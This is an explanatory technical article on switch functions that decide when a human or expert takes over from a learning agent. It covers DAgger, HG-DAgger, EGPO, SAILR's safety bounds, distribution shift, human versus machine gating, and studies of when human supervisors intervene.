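# Switch functions that decide when a human or expert takes over from a learning agent

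## What a switch function does

A switch function is a rule for choosing who controls a machine at each step of training, either the program learning the task or an expert that can already do it. The expert may be a person or a second program. Researchers use switch functions to train robots, simulated cars and game-playing agents, and recently language models that repair software. The purpose is to let the learning program practise in situations where it would do damage or make no progress on its own.

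A driving lesson works the same way. The learner drives, while the instructor has a second set of controls and usually does nothing. When the car drifts towards a parked van, the instructor steers it clear and returns control a few seconds later. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, modelled their training method, EGPO, on this lesson. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used this arrangement in a real car with an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. Their expert took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The period when the expert drives is called a takeover, and the return of control is called the hand-back.

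### The lesson in technical terms

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a two-seat electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, with a safety driver on board. Their small experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *state* s is the information the program has at a given step, which here was a camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. The *action* a is what the program does next, which here was to set a steering angle and a target speed. The *policy* π is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, written π(a|s). After each step the program receives a *reward* r, a number that scores the step, which here was based on forward speed. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and theirs ended when the safety driver took over. After 11 episodes, about a quarter of an hour, the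 better of their two versions drove the whole stretch without a takeover.

A good driver gives up a little speed now to avoid a crash later, so the program has to weigh future rewards as well as the present one. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count: a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its face value. Kendall and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for about a third of an immediate one. The *value function* V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy can expect from state s onwards:

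V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Q(s, a) is the same sum as V(s), except that the agent first takes action a and then returns to its policy. If Q(s, a) is well below V(s), then action a, such as full throttle before a sharp bend, is worse than what the policy usually does in that state. If penalties for harm replace rewards, the same two functions measure expected harm.

### The switch and the mixed policy

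Write π for the learner's policy and π_E for the expert's. The switch function T takes the value 1 when the expert acts and 0 when the learner acts. In the notation of Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, the behaviour that results is the *mixed policy*

π_b = T·π_E + (1 − T)·π.

With T at 0 or 1, the formula selects one of the two actions and never blends them, even though it looks like an average. If the instructor wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the learner wants to pass it on the right, the car goes left or right rather than into the middle.

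The formula is complete only when T depends on the state alone. Many switches test the action that the learner proposes. EGPO, whose expert is a trained driving program, checks how probable the proposal is under the expert's own policy and overrules it if the probability is too low. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, give the version for this case, in which G(s) is the probability that the learner proposes something the switch rejects:

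π_b(a|s) = (1 − T(s, a))·π(a|s) + G(s)·π_E(a|s).

Suppose the learner would brake with probability 0.7 and accelerate with probability 0.3, the switch rejects acceleration, and the expert would always steer left. The car then brakes 70% of the time and steers left 30% of the time. Without the G term, the probabilities would add up to 0.7 instead of one.

T can also depend on the last several states and actions. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) designed it this way in *Q-OIL* because the human supervisors they observed tended to step in after a period without progress. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a switch that does not depend on the state and randomly assigns each block of steps to the expert or the learner. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps that the expert controls. Whether a person or a program computes T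 is a separate choice. In a human-gated design, a person watches and takes over at will, as in Kelly and colleagues' car, while in a machine-gated design, a program determines when to switch, as in EGPO.

### One training step

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a loop that runs every 0.2 seconds. The robot reads the state s from its sensors, and the learner proposes an action. The switch then checks whether the human supervisor has taken the controls. If not, T = 0 and the learner's action goes to the motors. If the supervisor has taken over, T = 1 and the human's action goes to the motors instead.

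When the robot reaches a new state s′, the program stores the step as five items: s, the learner's proposal, the expert's action (blank if there was none), T, and s′. Methods that use a reward also store r. The program then updates the learner on a batch of past steps, half from takeovers and half from the learner's own driving, and the loop repeats. Each of the two robots learned its task within 15 minutes.

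The stored value of T records whether the human or the learner acted. Without it, a near miss in which the human took over to avoid a crash would look like good driving by the learner.

A learner can use such records in two ways. One is *imitation learning*, in which the program treats the expert's action in each state as correct and adjusts the policy to make that action more probable. This needs no reward, which is an advantage in driving, where Li, Peng and Zhou think it is intractable to write a single reward that covers overtaking, yielding and emergency stops. However, the learned policy rarely performs better than the expert.

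*Reinforcement learning* improves the policy using rewards rather than correct answers to copy. For each stored step, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state the agent reached. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q. Some methods of this kind can learn from steps by either driver, and the learner can outperform its teacher, as it did in Xue and colleagues' driving tests. But *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent without prior knowledge or a model of its surroundings learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. Many methods that use a switch combine copying with learning from value estimates.

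### Why recordings of an expert are not enough

In *behaviour cloning*, an expert records, say, a few hundred laps, and the program learns to copy them without driving during training. This makes training safe, but the method has a well-known flaw.

An expert's recordings contain the states that the expert gets into. When the learner makes a small error, it can enter a state that the recordings hardly cover, where it is more likely to err again and move further from the expert's path. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets on its own is called *distribution shift*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability e in the expert's states can make up to n²·e mistakes over n steps, because it has n chances to slip and one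 slip can spoil all the remaining steps. With e = 0.001 and n = 100, the formula allows 10 mistakes per run, compared with an average of 0.1 if slips had no after-effects. Errors can grow even faster in physical control. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), growth is at most quadratic when states and actions are discrete, but in some continuous systems errors compound exponentially, and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents it.

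More recordings do not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a program on laps that a human drove around a floating track in a kart-racing video game. The program kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so no recording showed what to do when pressed against one, and the cloned player would get stuck there.

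DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, was presented at a conference in 2011 and trains a program in rounds. In the first round the expert usually drives, and the program trains on the resulting data. In each later round the current learner drives, wholly or in part, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every state that comes up. These states and actions are added to the data from earlier rounds, and the program trains a new policy on all of it. The learner therefore gets expert advice about the situations its own driving leads to. With one lap of driving per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

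DAgger already contains a crude switch function. In round i, the expert controls each step with probability β_i, which falls towards zero over the rounds. Kelly and colleagues call this a weighted coin toss. In the Mario game, halving β every round gave an average distance of 3,030, against 2,980 when the learner took over completely after round one, so the gradual handover made little difference. It also does little for safety, because the learner is as likely to get control of a car just before a barrier as on an empty straight. And when the expert is a person, that person has to keep steering even while the learner controls the car. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer badly without feedback from the vehicle, so their design records the human's actions as data only while the human is in control.

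*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the coin toss, to train language models that fix software bugs over many turns, with a stronger model as the expert. Its two learners solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software issues, beating the best rival training method by 3.9 and 3.6 points. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler schedule, in which the learner starts the job and the expert takes over at a random turn. In one run the learner had spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, a state that an expert's own recordings would be unlikely to include.

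### Two ways to get it wrong

A switch that depends on the situation can do better than a coin, and it can fail in two directions.

A switch function can hand over too rarely. For example, the learner drives towards a parked car, T stays at 0, and the car crashes. A late takeover counts as the same failure, because the car still crashes if the instructor grabs the wheel two metres from the bumper.

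A switch function can also hand over too often. Xue and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner tries to overtake, but the expert, a cautious driver, prefers to follow. If the switch fires whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes, so the learner never discovers whether overtaking is worthwhile. A less visible problem is that the more the expert drives, the more the recorded data describes situations that the expert's skill produced, so distribution shift can return. Formal bounds exist for both errors, handing over too rarely and too often, but a change that reduces one tends to worsen the other.

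### Stopping the episode or carrying on

What happens after T turns to 1 matters as much as when it turns. In Kendall and colleagues' car, a takeover ended the episode. The safety driver took about ten seconds to return the car to the middle of the lane, and then a new attempt began. The learner received a failure signal but no demonstration of what to do instead. Kendall and colleagues also note that the signal weakens as the learner improves, because takeovers become rare.

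In EGPO, the expert continues the same episode and drives out of trouble, and its actions become training data. Li, Peng and Zhou add that this is also more practical than ending the episode, because nobody can instantly reset the world outside a simulator. Both papers wrongly cite Saunders and colleagues' scheme as one that merely ends the episode. In their scheme, the human replaces the dangerous action with a safe one, the learner receives a penalty, and the game continues.

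The machine can keep running after a takeover even if the learner's data stop there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method called SAILR, in which a backup policy guides the machine to safety after a takeover. The learner's data end at the takeover with a reward of −1, so the learner treats it as the end of the episode.

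### Notation

Papers in this field use different names for the same things. The switch may be called a gate, a guardian or an intervention function, the learner a student or novice, and the expert a teacher, supervisor or backup policy. Symbols also differ. Ross and colleagues write T for the number of steps, which is n above. The least consistent symbol is η. In EGPO it is a cutoff on probability, and in SAILR it is a cutoff on the *advantage*, meaning the extra danger of the learner's action compared with the backup policy's. In TS2C, the method of Xue and colleagues, η is the weight on safety costs, and the cutoff is written ε. The table uses a different symbol for each cutoff.

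| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, a, r | State, action, reward |
| π, π_E, π_b | Policy of the learner, policy of the expert, mixed policy |
| T | Switch function: 1 if the expert acts, 0 if the learner acts |
| γ | Discount factor |
| V(s), Q(s, a) | Expected discounted sum of rewards (or costs) from a state, or from an action in a state |
| p_min | Probability cutoff in EGPO: the expert takes over if π_E(a\|s) is below p_min |
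| η | Advantage cutoff in SAILR: the expert takes over if the learner's action adds more than η to the expected danger |
| ε | Value cutoff in TS2C: the expert takes over if the learner's choice would lower the expected return by more than ε |

With the policies held fixed, raising the cutoff p_min makes the switch stricter and takeovers more frequent, while raising either of the cutoffs η and ε makes the switch more lenient.

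## What it costs to intervene too rarely or too often

Wagener and colleagues proved a theorem that bounds both the loss from intervening too rarely and the loss from intervening too often. It applies to SAILR, their method in which a backup policy takes over when the learner's action would increase the danger by more than η. The theorem quantifies the tradeoff, but its safety bound is informative only when η is very small.

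### A test of relative danger

SAILR's backup policy, written μ, does not need to be good at the task, and in one of the experiments it only brakes. A crash costs 1, and the analysis treats it as final, so a run can incur the cost only once. The danger D(s, a) is the expected discounted cost if the learner takes action a in state s and μ drives from then on. D(s, μ) is the danger if μ takes control straight away. The switch compares the two:

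T = 1 if D(s, a) − D(s, μ) > η, otherwise T = 0.

Suppose η is 0.02 and a car approaches an icy bend. The learner proposes to keep its speed, which has a danger of 0.06, while μ would brake, which has a danger of 0.01. The difference is 0.05, which is above η, so μ takes over. Now suppose the car is already sliding towards the barrier. The danger is 0.90 if μ takes over and 0.91 with the learner's proposed steering. The difference is 0.01, which is below η, so the learner keeps control.

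A switch with a fixed limit on D(s, a), say 0.05, would also take over during the slide. Every action there exceeds the limit, so the learner would never act, and the car would crash about as often. Several earlier methods use such rules, which Wagener and colleagues consider overly conservative in states like this. Their relative test lets the learner act where μ cannot help either, and the learner may find a way out that μ lacks. For the same reason, μ only has to be safe when it starts from the states in which runs begin.

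### Why the learner's episode ends at a takeover

Ordinary rewards in SAILR lie between 0 and 1, and if the learner crashes, it receives 0 from then on. A takeover ends the learner's record with a penalty of −1, so it is worse for the learner than a crash.

In effect, the learner trains on a modified task in which every blocked action leads to a dead end. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this task without special methods for handling safety constraints. As long as every state offers some permitted action, the best policy for the modified task never triggers a takeover, so the designer can remove the switch after training, which is the aim of the method.

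### The two bounds

Let ε be the training error, meaning how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. With the switch removed, the learned policy satisfies

loss of return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

added danger ≤ (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The first line compares the learned policy with the best policy for the original task. P is the discounted probability that the switch would interrupt that best policy, with an interruption at step t weighted by γ^t. The second line compares the learned policy's danger with the estimated danger of having μ act from the start. The term σ measures error in the danger estimate and is zero if the estimate is exact or consistently pessimistic.

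With γ = 0.99, σ = 0 and no training error, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the best policy is interrupted, it loses at most 101 points, which is the penalty of 1 plus the 100 points it might still have earned. Wagener and colleagues round this up to 200. If P = 0.01, the published bound on the loss is therefore 2 points out of 100, and the unrounded bound is 1.01.

The safety bound is much more demanding because the learner can use the allowance η at every step. With γ = 0.99, a long discounted run counts as about 100 steps, so a learner that adds 0.0005 to the danger at each step adds 0.05 to the failure probability. At η = 0.01 the bound reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing.

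The proof contains a tighter inequality, which accounts for the fact that a machine can crash only once. If μ is perfectly safe from the start, this inequality limits the failure probability to at most η/(1 − γ + η).

| Cutoff η | Published limit on failure probability | Sharper limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 (no guarantee) | 0.50 |
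| 0.08 | 8 (no guarantee) | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 20 (no guarantee) | 0.95 |

The sharper version never becomes completely empty, but a failure probability of up to one half is not much of a guarantee either.

Raising η blocks fewer actions, so P can only fall, but the safety bound rises in proportion to η. This is the formal tradeoff between intervening too often and too rarely. A designer can't use the theorem to choose η, because P depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training.

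A better backup policy makes the tradeoff milder. Among the safest rules with η = 0, the one whose backup policy μ is as safe as possible lets the learner explore most freely. If the best policy for the task also carries no risk, this rule never interrupts it, so P is zero and safety does not reduce return.

### How much the safety bound promises

The failure probability in the theorem is discounted too, so late crashes add little to it. At five decisions a second, a policy that is certain to crash after 100 seconds (step 500) has a discounted failure probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

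Training error is a second weakness. The safety bound adds the learner's shortfall ε to a probability, but ε is measured on the scale of returns, which runs to 100. Coming within one point of the best return is very good by ordinary standards, yet ε = 1 alone brings the bound to at least 1, so it guarantees nothing. A larger penalty helps because the general form of the theorem divides ε by the penalty. With a penalty of 20, a shortfall of one point adds only 0.05 to the bound, and the unrounded loss of return for P = 0.01 rises only from 1.01 to 1.2, before training error. But very large penalties make the learner's estimates noisy and can destabilise training.

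The danger estimate must also be very accurate. If it is wrong by up to δ, σ can be as large as (1 + γ)δ. An error of half a percentage point then uses up almost the whole bound, even when η is zero.

### Tests on two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues first tested SAILR on a simulated point robot. The robot earned reward for circling quickly at a radius of 5, but it had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line on either side, so it could not follow the whole circle. The backup policy braked until the robot stopped. The team estimated the danger in three ways: with a neural network fitted to ten million examples, with a simulator that used the robot's true mass, and with one that used half that mass. The rival methods treated safety as a constraint on the learner's optimisation. All three versions of SAILR beat them on return, safety after training and number of violations during training.

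These runs used a cautious danger score that began to rise before the robot reached the edge. With a plain score that counted only actual violations, only the version with the accurate simulator combined safe training with a high return. When the simulator used half the true mass with the plain score, violations mounted during training and the learned policy became both less safe and worse at the task, which is the kind of damage σ represents.

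The second robot was a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for forward speed. One part of its body had to stay between heights of 0.4 and 1. In one version, μ planned 16 steps ahead to keep it there. SAILR again had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than its rivals, and the learned policy was consistently safe without the switch. This held even when the planner used the wrong mass for the robot.

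The cutoff η was 0.2 in this version and 0.08 for the point robot's neural network. At these values the published safety bound is 20 and 8, respectively, so it guaranteed nothing. The good results support the method but do not test the theorem's numerical bound.

A simpler switch for the half-cheetah predicted the height only one step ahead and ended the episode if the proposed action would take the height outside a slightly narrower range, 0.4 to 0.9. There were no violations during training with this switch, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once the experimenters removed the switch.

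### Every blocked state needs a permitted action

Wagener and colleagues think the simple switch failed because it sometimes blocked every action. A runner may already be pitching forward so fast that its body will leave the allowed range whatever it does next. The switch, which checks only one step ahead, then blocks all its actions, but the mistake happened several steps earlier, when the switch let it through. The learner receives the penalty too late, and the reward for running fast can outweigh it.

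In their small example, a robot can choose a safe route that earns nothing, or a route that earns 1 and leads to a state where the only action is fatal. The switch blocks that action, and the robot receives a penalty of −1. With γ = 0.99, the second route is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is more than the safe route's 0, so the best policy for the modified task always takes it. A robot that learns this policy needs the switch to step in every time during training and always fails afterwards.

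A larger penalty solves this example but not the general problem. If the fatal state is 500 steps away, discounting shrinks a penalty of 100 to 0.66, which is still less than the reward of 1. The penalty sweep for the half-cheetah fits this explanation. With the 16-step planner, any penalty above zero made the learner safe, whereas the one-step switch needed a relatively large penalty.

If the learner has the same actions available as μ, SAILR's relative test never blocks all of them, because the least dangerous is no more dangerous than what μ would do. The learner cannot trigger an external emergency stop itself, so for that kind of backup the theorem needs the extra assumption that every state where the switch can block an action also offers a permitted one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) add in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that an action may trigger no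 emergency stop and still lead to states where a stop is unavoidable, so a learner trained to avoid stops has to avoid that action too.

### The cost in data

SAILR's learner trains only on states it reached by its own actions, so the harm from too many takeovers appears in P. Methods that train on the expert's steps face distribution shift instead, which Xue and colleagues bound in their Theorem 3.2.

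Write d_b for the distribution of states in the data, which the mixed policy produces, and d for the distribution the learner would produce alone. Both give earlier steps more weight. The distance ‖d_b − d‖ adds up the differences in probability over all states, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no state in common. The same measure, applied to the action probabilities of expert and learner in one state, gives their disagreement there. The theorem is

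‖d_b − d‖ ≤ β · γ/(1 − γ) · (average disagreement between expert and learner).

The proof starts from an earlier result, which limits the distance between the state distributions of any two policies to γ/(1 − γ) times their average disagreement. The mixed policy differs from the learner only during takeovers, so only disagreement in those steps contributes to the bound. The *weighted intervention rate* β is the share of all disagreement between expert and learner that falls in those steps. Behaviour cloning, where the expert is in control throughout, has β = 1.

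β can be high even when the intervention rate is low. Suppose the expert controls 5% of steps, and in those steps the expert and the agent would never choose the same action, so their disagreement is 2. In the other 95% it is 0.1. The average disagreement is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195. Takeovers contribute 0.1 of that, so β is 0.1 / 0.195 ≈ 0.51. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the distance is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, far above the possible maximum of 2.

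If the switch chose the expert's 5% of steps at random, with the same levels of disagreement, β would be 0.05 and the bound about 0.97, but the takeovers would not be timed to prevent crashes. A switch that steps in when the learner is about to act very differently from the expert concentrates most of the disagreement in its takeovers, which weakens the guarantee about the data.

A related theorem by Xue and colleagues shows that the gap between the mixed policy's return and the learner's own is at most β/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward times the average disagreement. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this bound reaches 100, the highest possible return, when the expert controls just one step in 200 and disagreement is at its maximum. A high score during training therefore guarantees little about how the learner will do alone. Xue and colleagues keep takeovers rare for this reason,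 setting the cutoffs in TS2C so that the expert controls less than 5% of steps on average.

Two later papers build on this kind of analysis but don't tighten the data bound. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses Theorem 3.2 to derive a lower bound on the return of a mixed driving policy. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the mixed policy's return relative to the expert's, but makes no formal claim that the safety constraints hold.

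### Newer theory and tests

A good enough switch that stays on after training can eliminate the loss in return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a perfect switch, which blocks an action only if it could take the machine to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. It proves that a learner trained with this switch can eventually match the best policy that never fails. This agrees with SAILR's theorem, since a perfect switch never interrupts such a policy and P is therefore zero. The learner receives no penalty for a blocked proposal and may keep making it, so the designer cannot remove the switch. The proof also does not cover how fast the learner improves.

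Nobody can compute a perfect switch for most robots, because the exact method, according to Oh and colleagues, does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their simulated car had more than 40, so they tested two approximations on two driving tasks. The first simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task. The second relied on a learned danger estimate and had some violations, though fewer than a learner without a switch. Frequent takeovers do not always hold a learner back. In the task of circling fast inside a walled square, the first switch led to faster learning and a higher final return than no switch, probably because the learner spent no time on attempts that ended at the wall.

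Simulated legged robots provide a more direct test of the gap between training with a switch and acting alone. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) let a recovery policy take over whenever a robot's height and tilt left a safe region, which they enlarged during training. Their theorem bounds the gap in return in terms of the share of time the learner alone would spend outside the region. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if that share is below 1%. The experimenters can't observe this share during training, because the recovery policy keeps bringing the robot back. They can observe only how often the recovery policy acts, and they leave a guarantee based on that frequency as an open problem.

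In practice the gap was often much smaller than the theorem allows. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned policy scored 2,698 late in training with the recovery policy on, and 3,124 when evaluated with it off. It still fell 90 times in that evaluation, while a policy trained without a switch fell 939 times. On Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog, the recovery policy was still active in about 5% of steps at the end of training, and the learned policy did worse without it.

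In the same experiments, a standard learner with no switch to intervene fell about 37,600 times while training on Ant and ended with a score of 259. SafeExplorer fell 866 times. A rival method with the same switch and recovery policy used the data differently and fell about 52,000 times, so the switch alone does not explain the difference. Training the recovery policy also required falls. Counting those, SafeExplorer's total on Ant was still half that of the standard learner, although several later training runs could share the same recovery policy. On another robot, poor recovery policies led to roughly three times as many falls as having no switch.

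Rare takeovers cause a further problem when they are the learner's only source of information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated moon lander without a task reward, using an emergency stop that fired when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. In other tests, the stop fired when an action was worse than the expert's by more than a set tolerance. Avoiding stops worked well with a small tolerance but worse as the tolerance grew, because more bad policies triggered no stop. Pronovost and colleagues got better results by also keeping the learner close to its starting policy, provided that policy already included some useful knowledge of the task.

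Both errors also appear when a stronger language model, the teacher, takes over parts of a weaker model's work during training. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) argues that a fixed rule gives the learner unnecessary help when the two models are close and too little correction when they are far apart. In its method, the teacher takes over when a disagreement score passes a cutoff, and writes more paragraphs when the score is higher. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues against hard cutoffs because a small error in the estimated disagreement can abruptly change which model is in control. Its method makes a takeover more probable as disagreement grows, but never certain, so the learner still acts some of the time.

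Neither approach guarantees that a takeover helps. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that disagreement can reflect a harmless alternative, and that it does not reveal errors that both models share. It cites a study that compared how the learner continued with and without a takeover, and found that some takeovers at high disagreement made the outcome worse.

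## Who should decide: the human or a program

SAILR's guarantees depend on a cutoff that a program checks at every step. A person supervising a robot has no fixed cutoff and may be looking elsewhere when the robot gets into trouble. Many researchers still let the person decide, because people recognise dangers that nobody thought to include in the program.

### HG-DAgger step by step

HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, is the standard human-gated design. It starts with behaviour cloning. In their driving task the expert drove alone until the program had recorded 10,000 actions, and the first policy trained on those. The learner then drives while the expert watches. The states that the expert considers safe form the *permitted set* P, and the switch is

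T(s) = 1 if s is outside P, otherwise T(s) = 0.

P exists only in the expert's judgement, so nobody writes it down. When the car leaves P, the expert steers it back to a safe state. The program pairs what the learner's sensors showed during these recoveries with what the expert did. After each round, it retrains the learner on all the data so far, as in DAgger. Kelly and colleagues collected 2,000 expert actions in each of five rounds, except the last, which had fewer because the learner seldom needed help by then.

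The car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behaviour cloning or DAgger. DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, possibly because the expert steered less well as the coin toss handed over control less often. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. The cloned policy and DAgger's policy each drove only about a kilometre, and a policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without one. Kelly and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason for more testing.

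They also used the takeovers to set a threshold for a program. Their learner is a group of neural networks. They call the spread of the networks' answers *doubt*, and it tends to be high in situations that the data cover poorly. The program logs the doubt at each takeover, and the threshold is the average of the last quarter of the log. In simulation, runs that started above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. Training in which a human decides when to take over can therefore provide an initial threshold for a program that makes that decision.

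HG-DAgger is still used for much harder tasks. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) applied four rounds of it to eight tasks on three kinds of robot, including one that prepares breakfast bowls. The operator takes over by touching a grip on a pair of model arms, which move with the robot so that the operator's hands start in the right position. With 100 corrected runs per task, success rose by an average of 68 percentage points and reached at least 90% on every task. The same number of extra demonstrations added only 33 points. The study compared ways of collecting and using human corrections, so it does not show whether a machine gate would have done better or worse.

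### What people notice and what watching costs

Kelly and colleagues had to stop some test drives because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. Their learner received seven numbers describing the car's position, heading and speed, the lane edges and the simulated obstacles. A switch computed from those numbers could not have reacted to a pedestrian, but a person can do so without special instruction.

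A human gate also needs no threshold. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) points out that earlier machine gates needed tuning for each task or a preset intervention rate. Choosing these settings also takes up the expert's time, and a fixed setting does not adjust as the learner improves.

The main cost of a human gate is attention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that constant monitoring is a heavy burden and becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots. They define *supervisor burden* as

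B = C·(L + I),

where C is the expected number of takeovers in an episode, L is the delay of switching to the human and back, and I is the length of a takeover. Suppose a robot needs four takeovers in ten minutes, each with 10 seconds of human control and 2 seconds of switching. The burden is 4 × 12 = 48 seconds. Ten such robots would need 8 minutes of help in every ten, so one person could just about serve them all if the calls never overlapped.

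The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is small with a reliable machine gate but takes up the whole session with a human gate. In this example, a human gate for one robot therefore takes the full ten minutes of a person's time rather than 48 seconds. A person also cannot simply watch ten robots at once. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that an operator's workload rises and awareness of the situation falls as the number of robots grows, which can lead to missed takeovers. Hoque and colleagues' own user study, with three simulated robots per person, favoured their machine gate.

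Supervisors also differ in where they look. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots working, then asked them why their gaze had moved. Participants shared some gaze patterns, but other patterns varied by person and scenario. A screen layout that helps one supervisor notice trouble may therefore not help another.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) measured how much alerts help a busy supervisor. Twenty people, most of them beginners, each supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from a learned rule. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new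 for 10 seconds. The learned rule took into account whether the robot was likely to recover alone and whether human help was likely to be useful. In all three sessions, the person decided whether to intervene.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
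| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found it hard to divide their attention and valued the alerts most while they were busy with the objects. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between sessions. They rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, although the learned rule gave better results. Supervisors' ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between gates. The robot was not learning during these sessions, so the experiment measured supervision and not the quality of the training data.

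### When people take over

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*). Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint, and the experimenters then simulated the outcome. Beginners stepped in earliest, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping. People with more experience waited longer because they knew that the robot often freed itself.

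Interventions by the two more experienced groups produced significantly more exploration than leaving the robot alone, but beginners' interventions did not. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any help. Confidence was a poor guide to skill, as beginners rated theirs at 7.0 out of 10, the middle group at 4.2 and the most experienced group at 6.8. The most experienced group's results are less certain because it had only five participants.

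Teegavarapu and colleagues studied takeovers during training. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled roughly 40,000. To judge these steps, they trained a separate policy for each task and used its value function, V*, to measure how close the robot was to success.

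The real supervisors took over when the learner had made no recent progress, with V* level or falling over several steps. Just before a takeover, the learner's actions were about as good, relative to the best available, as at other times. Many simulated supervisors instead take over when the learner's current action is much worse than the best one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of the human gate:

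probability of a takeover = p₁ if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < c, otherwise p₀.

s_t is the current state, s_{t−k} is the state k steps earlier, and p₁ is larger than p₀. The best fit to the human data had k = 9 and c = −0.158, so the higher probability applies only when the robot has ended up clearly farther from the goal. In these tasks, V* is roughly 0.99^d when the goal is d steps away. For example, a fall in V* from 0.60 to 0.44 means the robot has gone from about 51 steps away to about 82.

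The same state can therefore lead to different decisions. A gripper 60 steps from its goal would probably be left alone if it had been 70 steps away a moment ago, but not if it had been 20 steps away.

The model predicts individual takeovers poorly. On held-out human data, it identified 61% of the steps where a human intervened, but only 17.5% of its positive predictions were correct. A model based on the quality of the current action identified 45% of those steps, and 11% of its positive predictions were correct. The tasks also put no one in danger, and drivers who fear a crash may use other cues.

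The corrections were far from expert. After an average human action during a takeover, the goal was 3.2 times as many steps away as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations recorded in advance. Nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. People also sometimes used a different strategy from the learner's eventual one, such as grasping an object from the other side. These findings led Teegavarapu and colleagues to design a training method, Q-OIL, that treats corrections as hints about where to explore.

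Machine gates can also detect stalled progress. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that scores progress on the task to decide when to call a human operator.

### What a late takeover teaches

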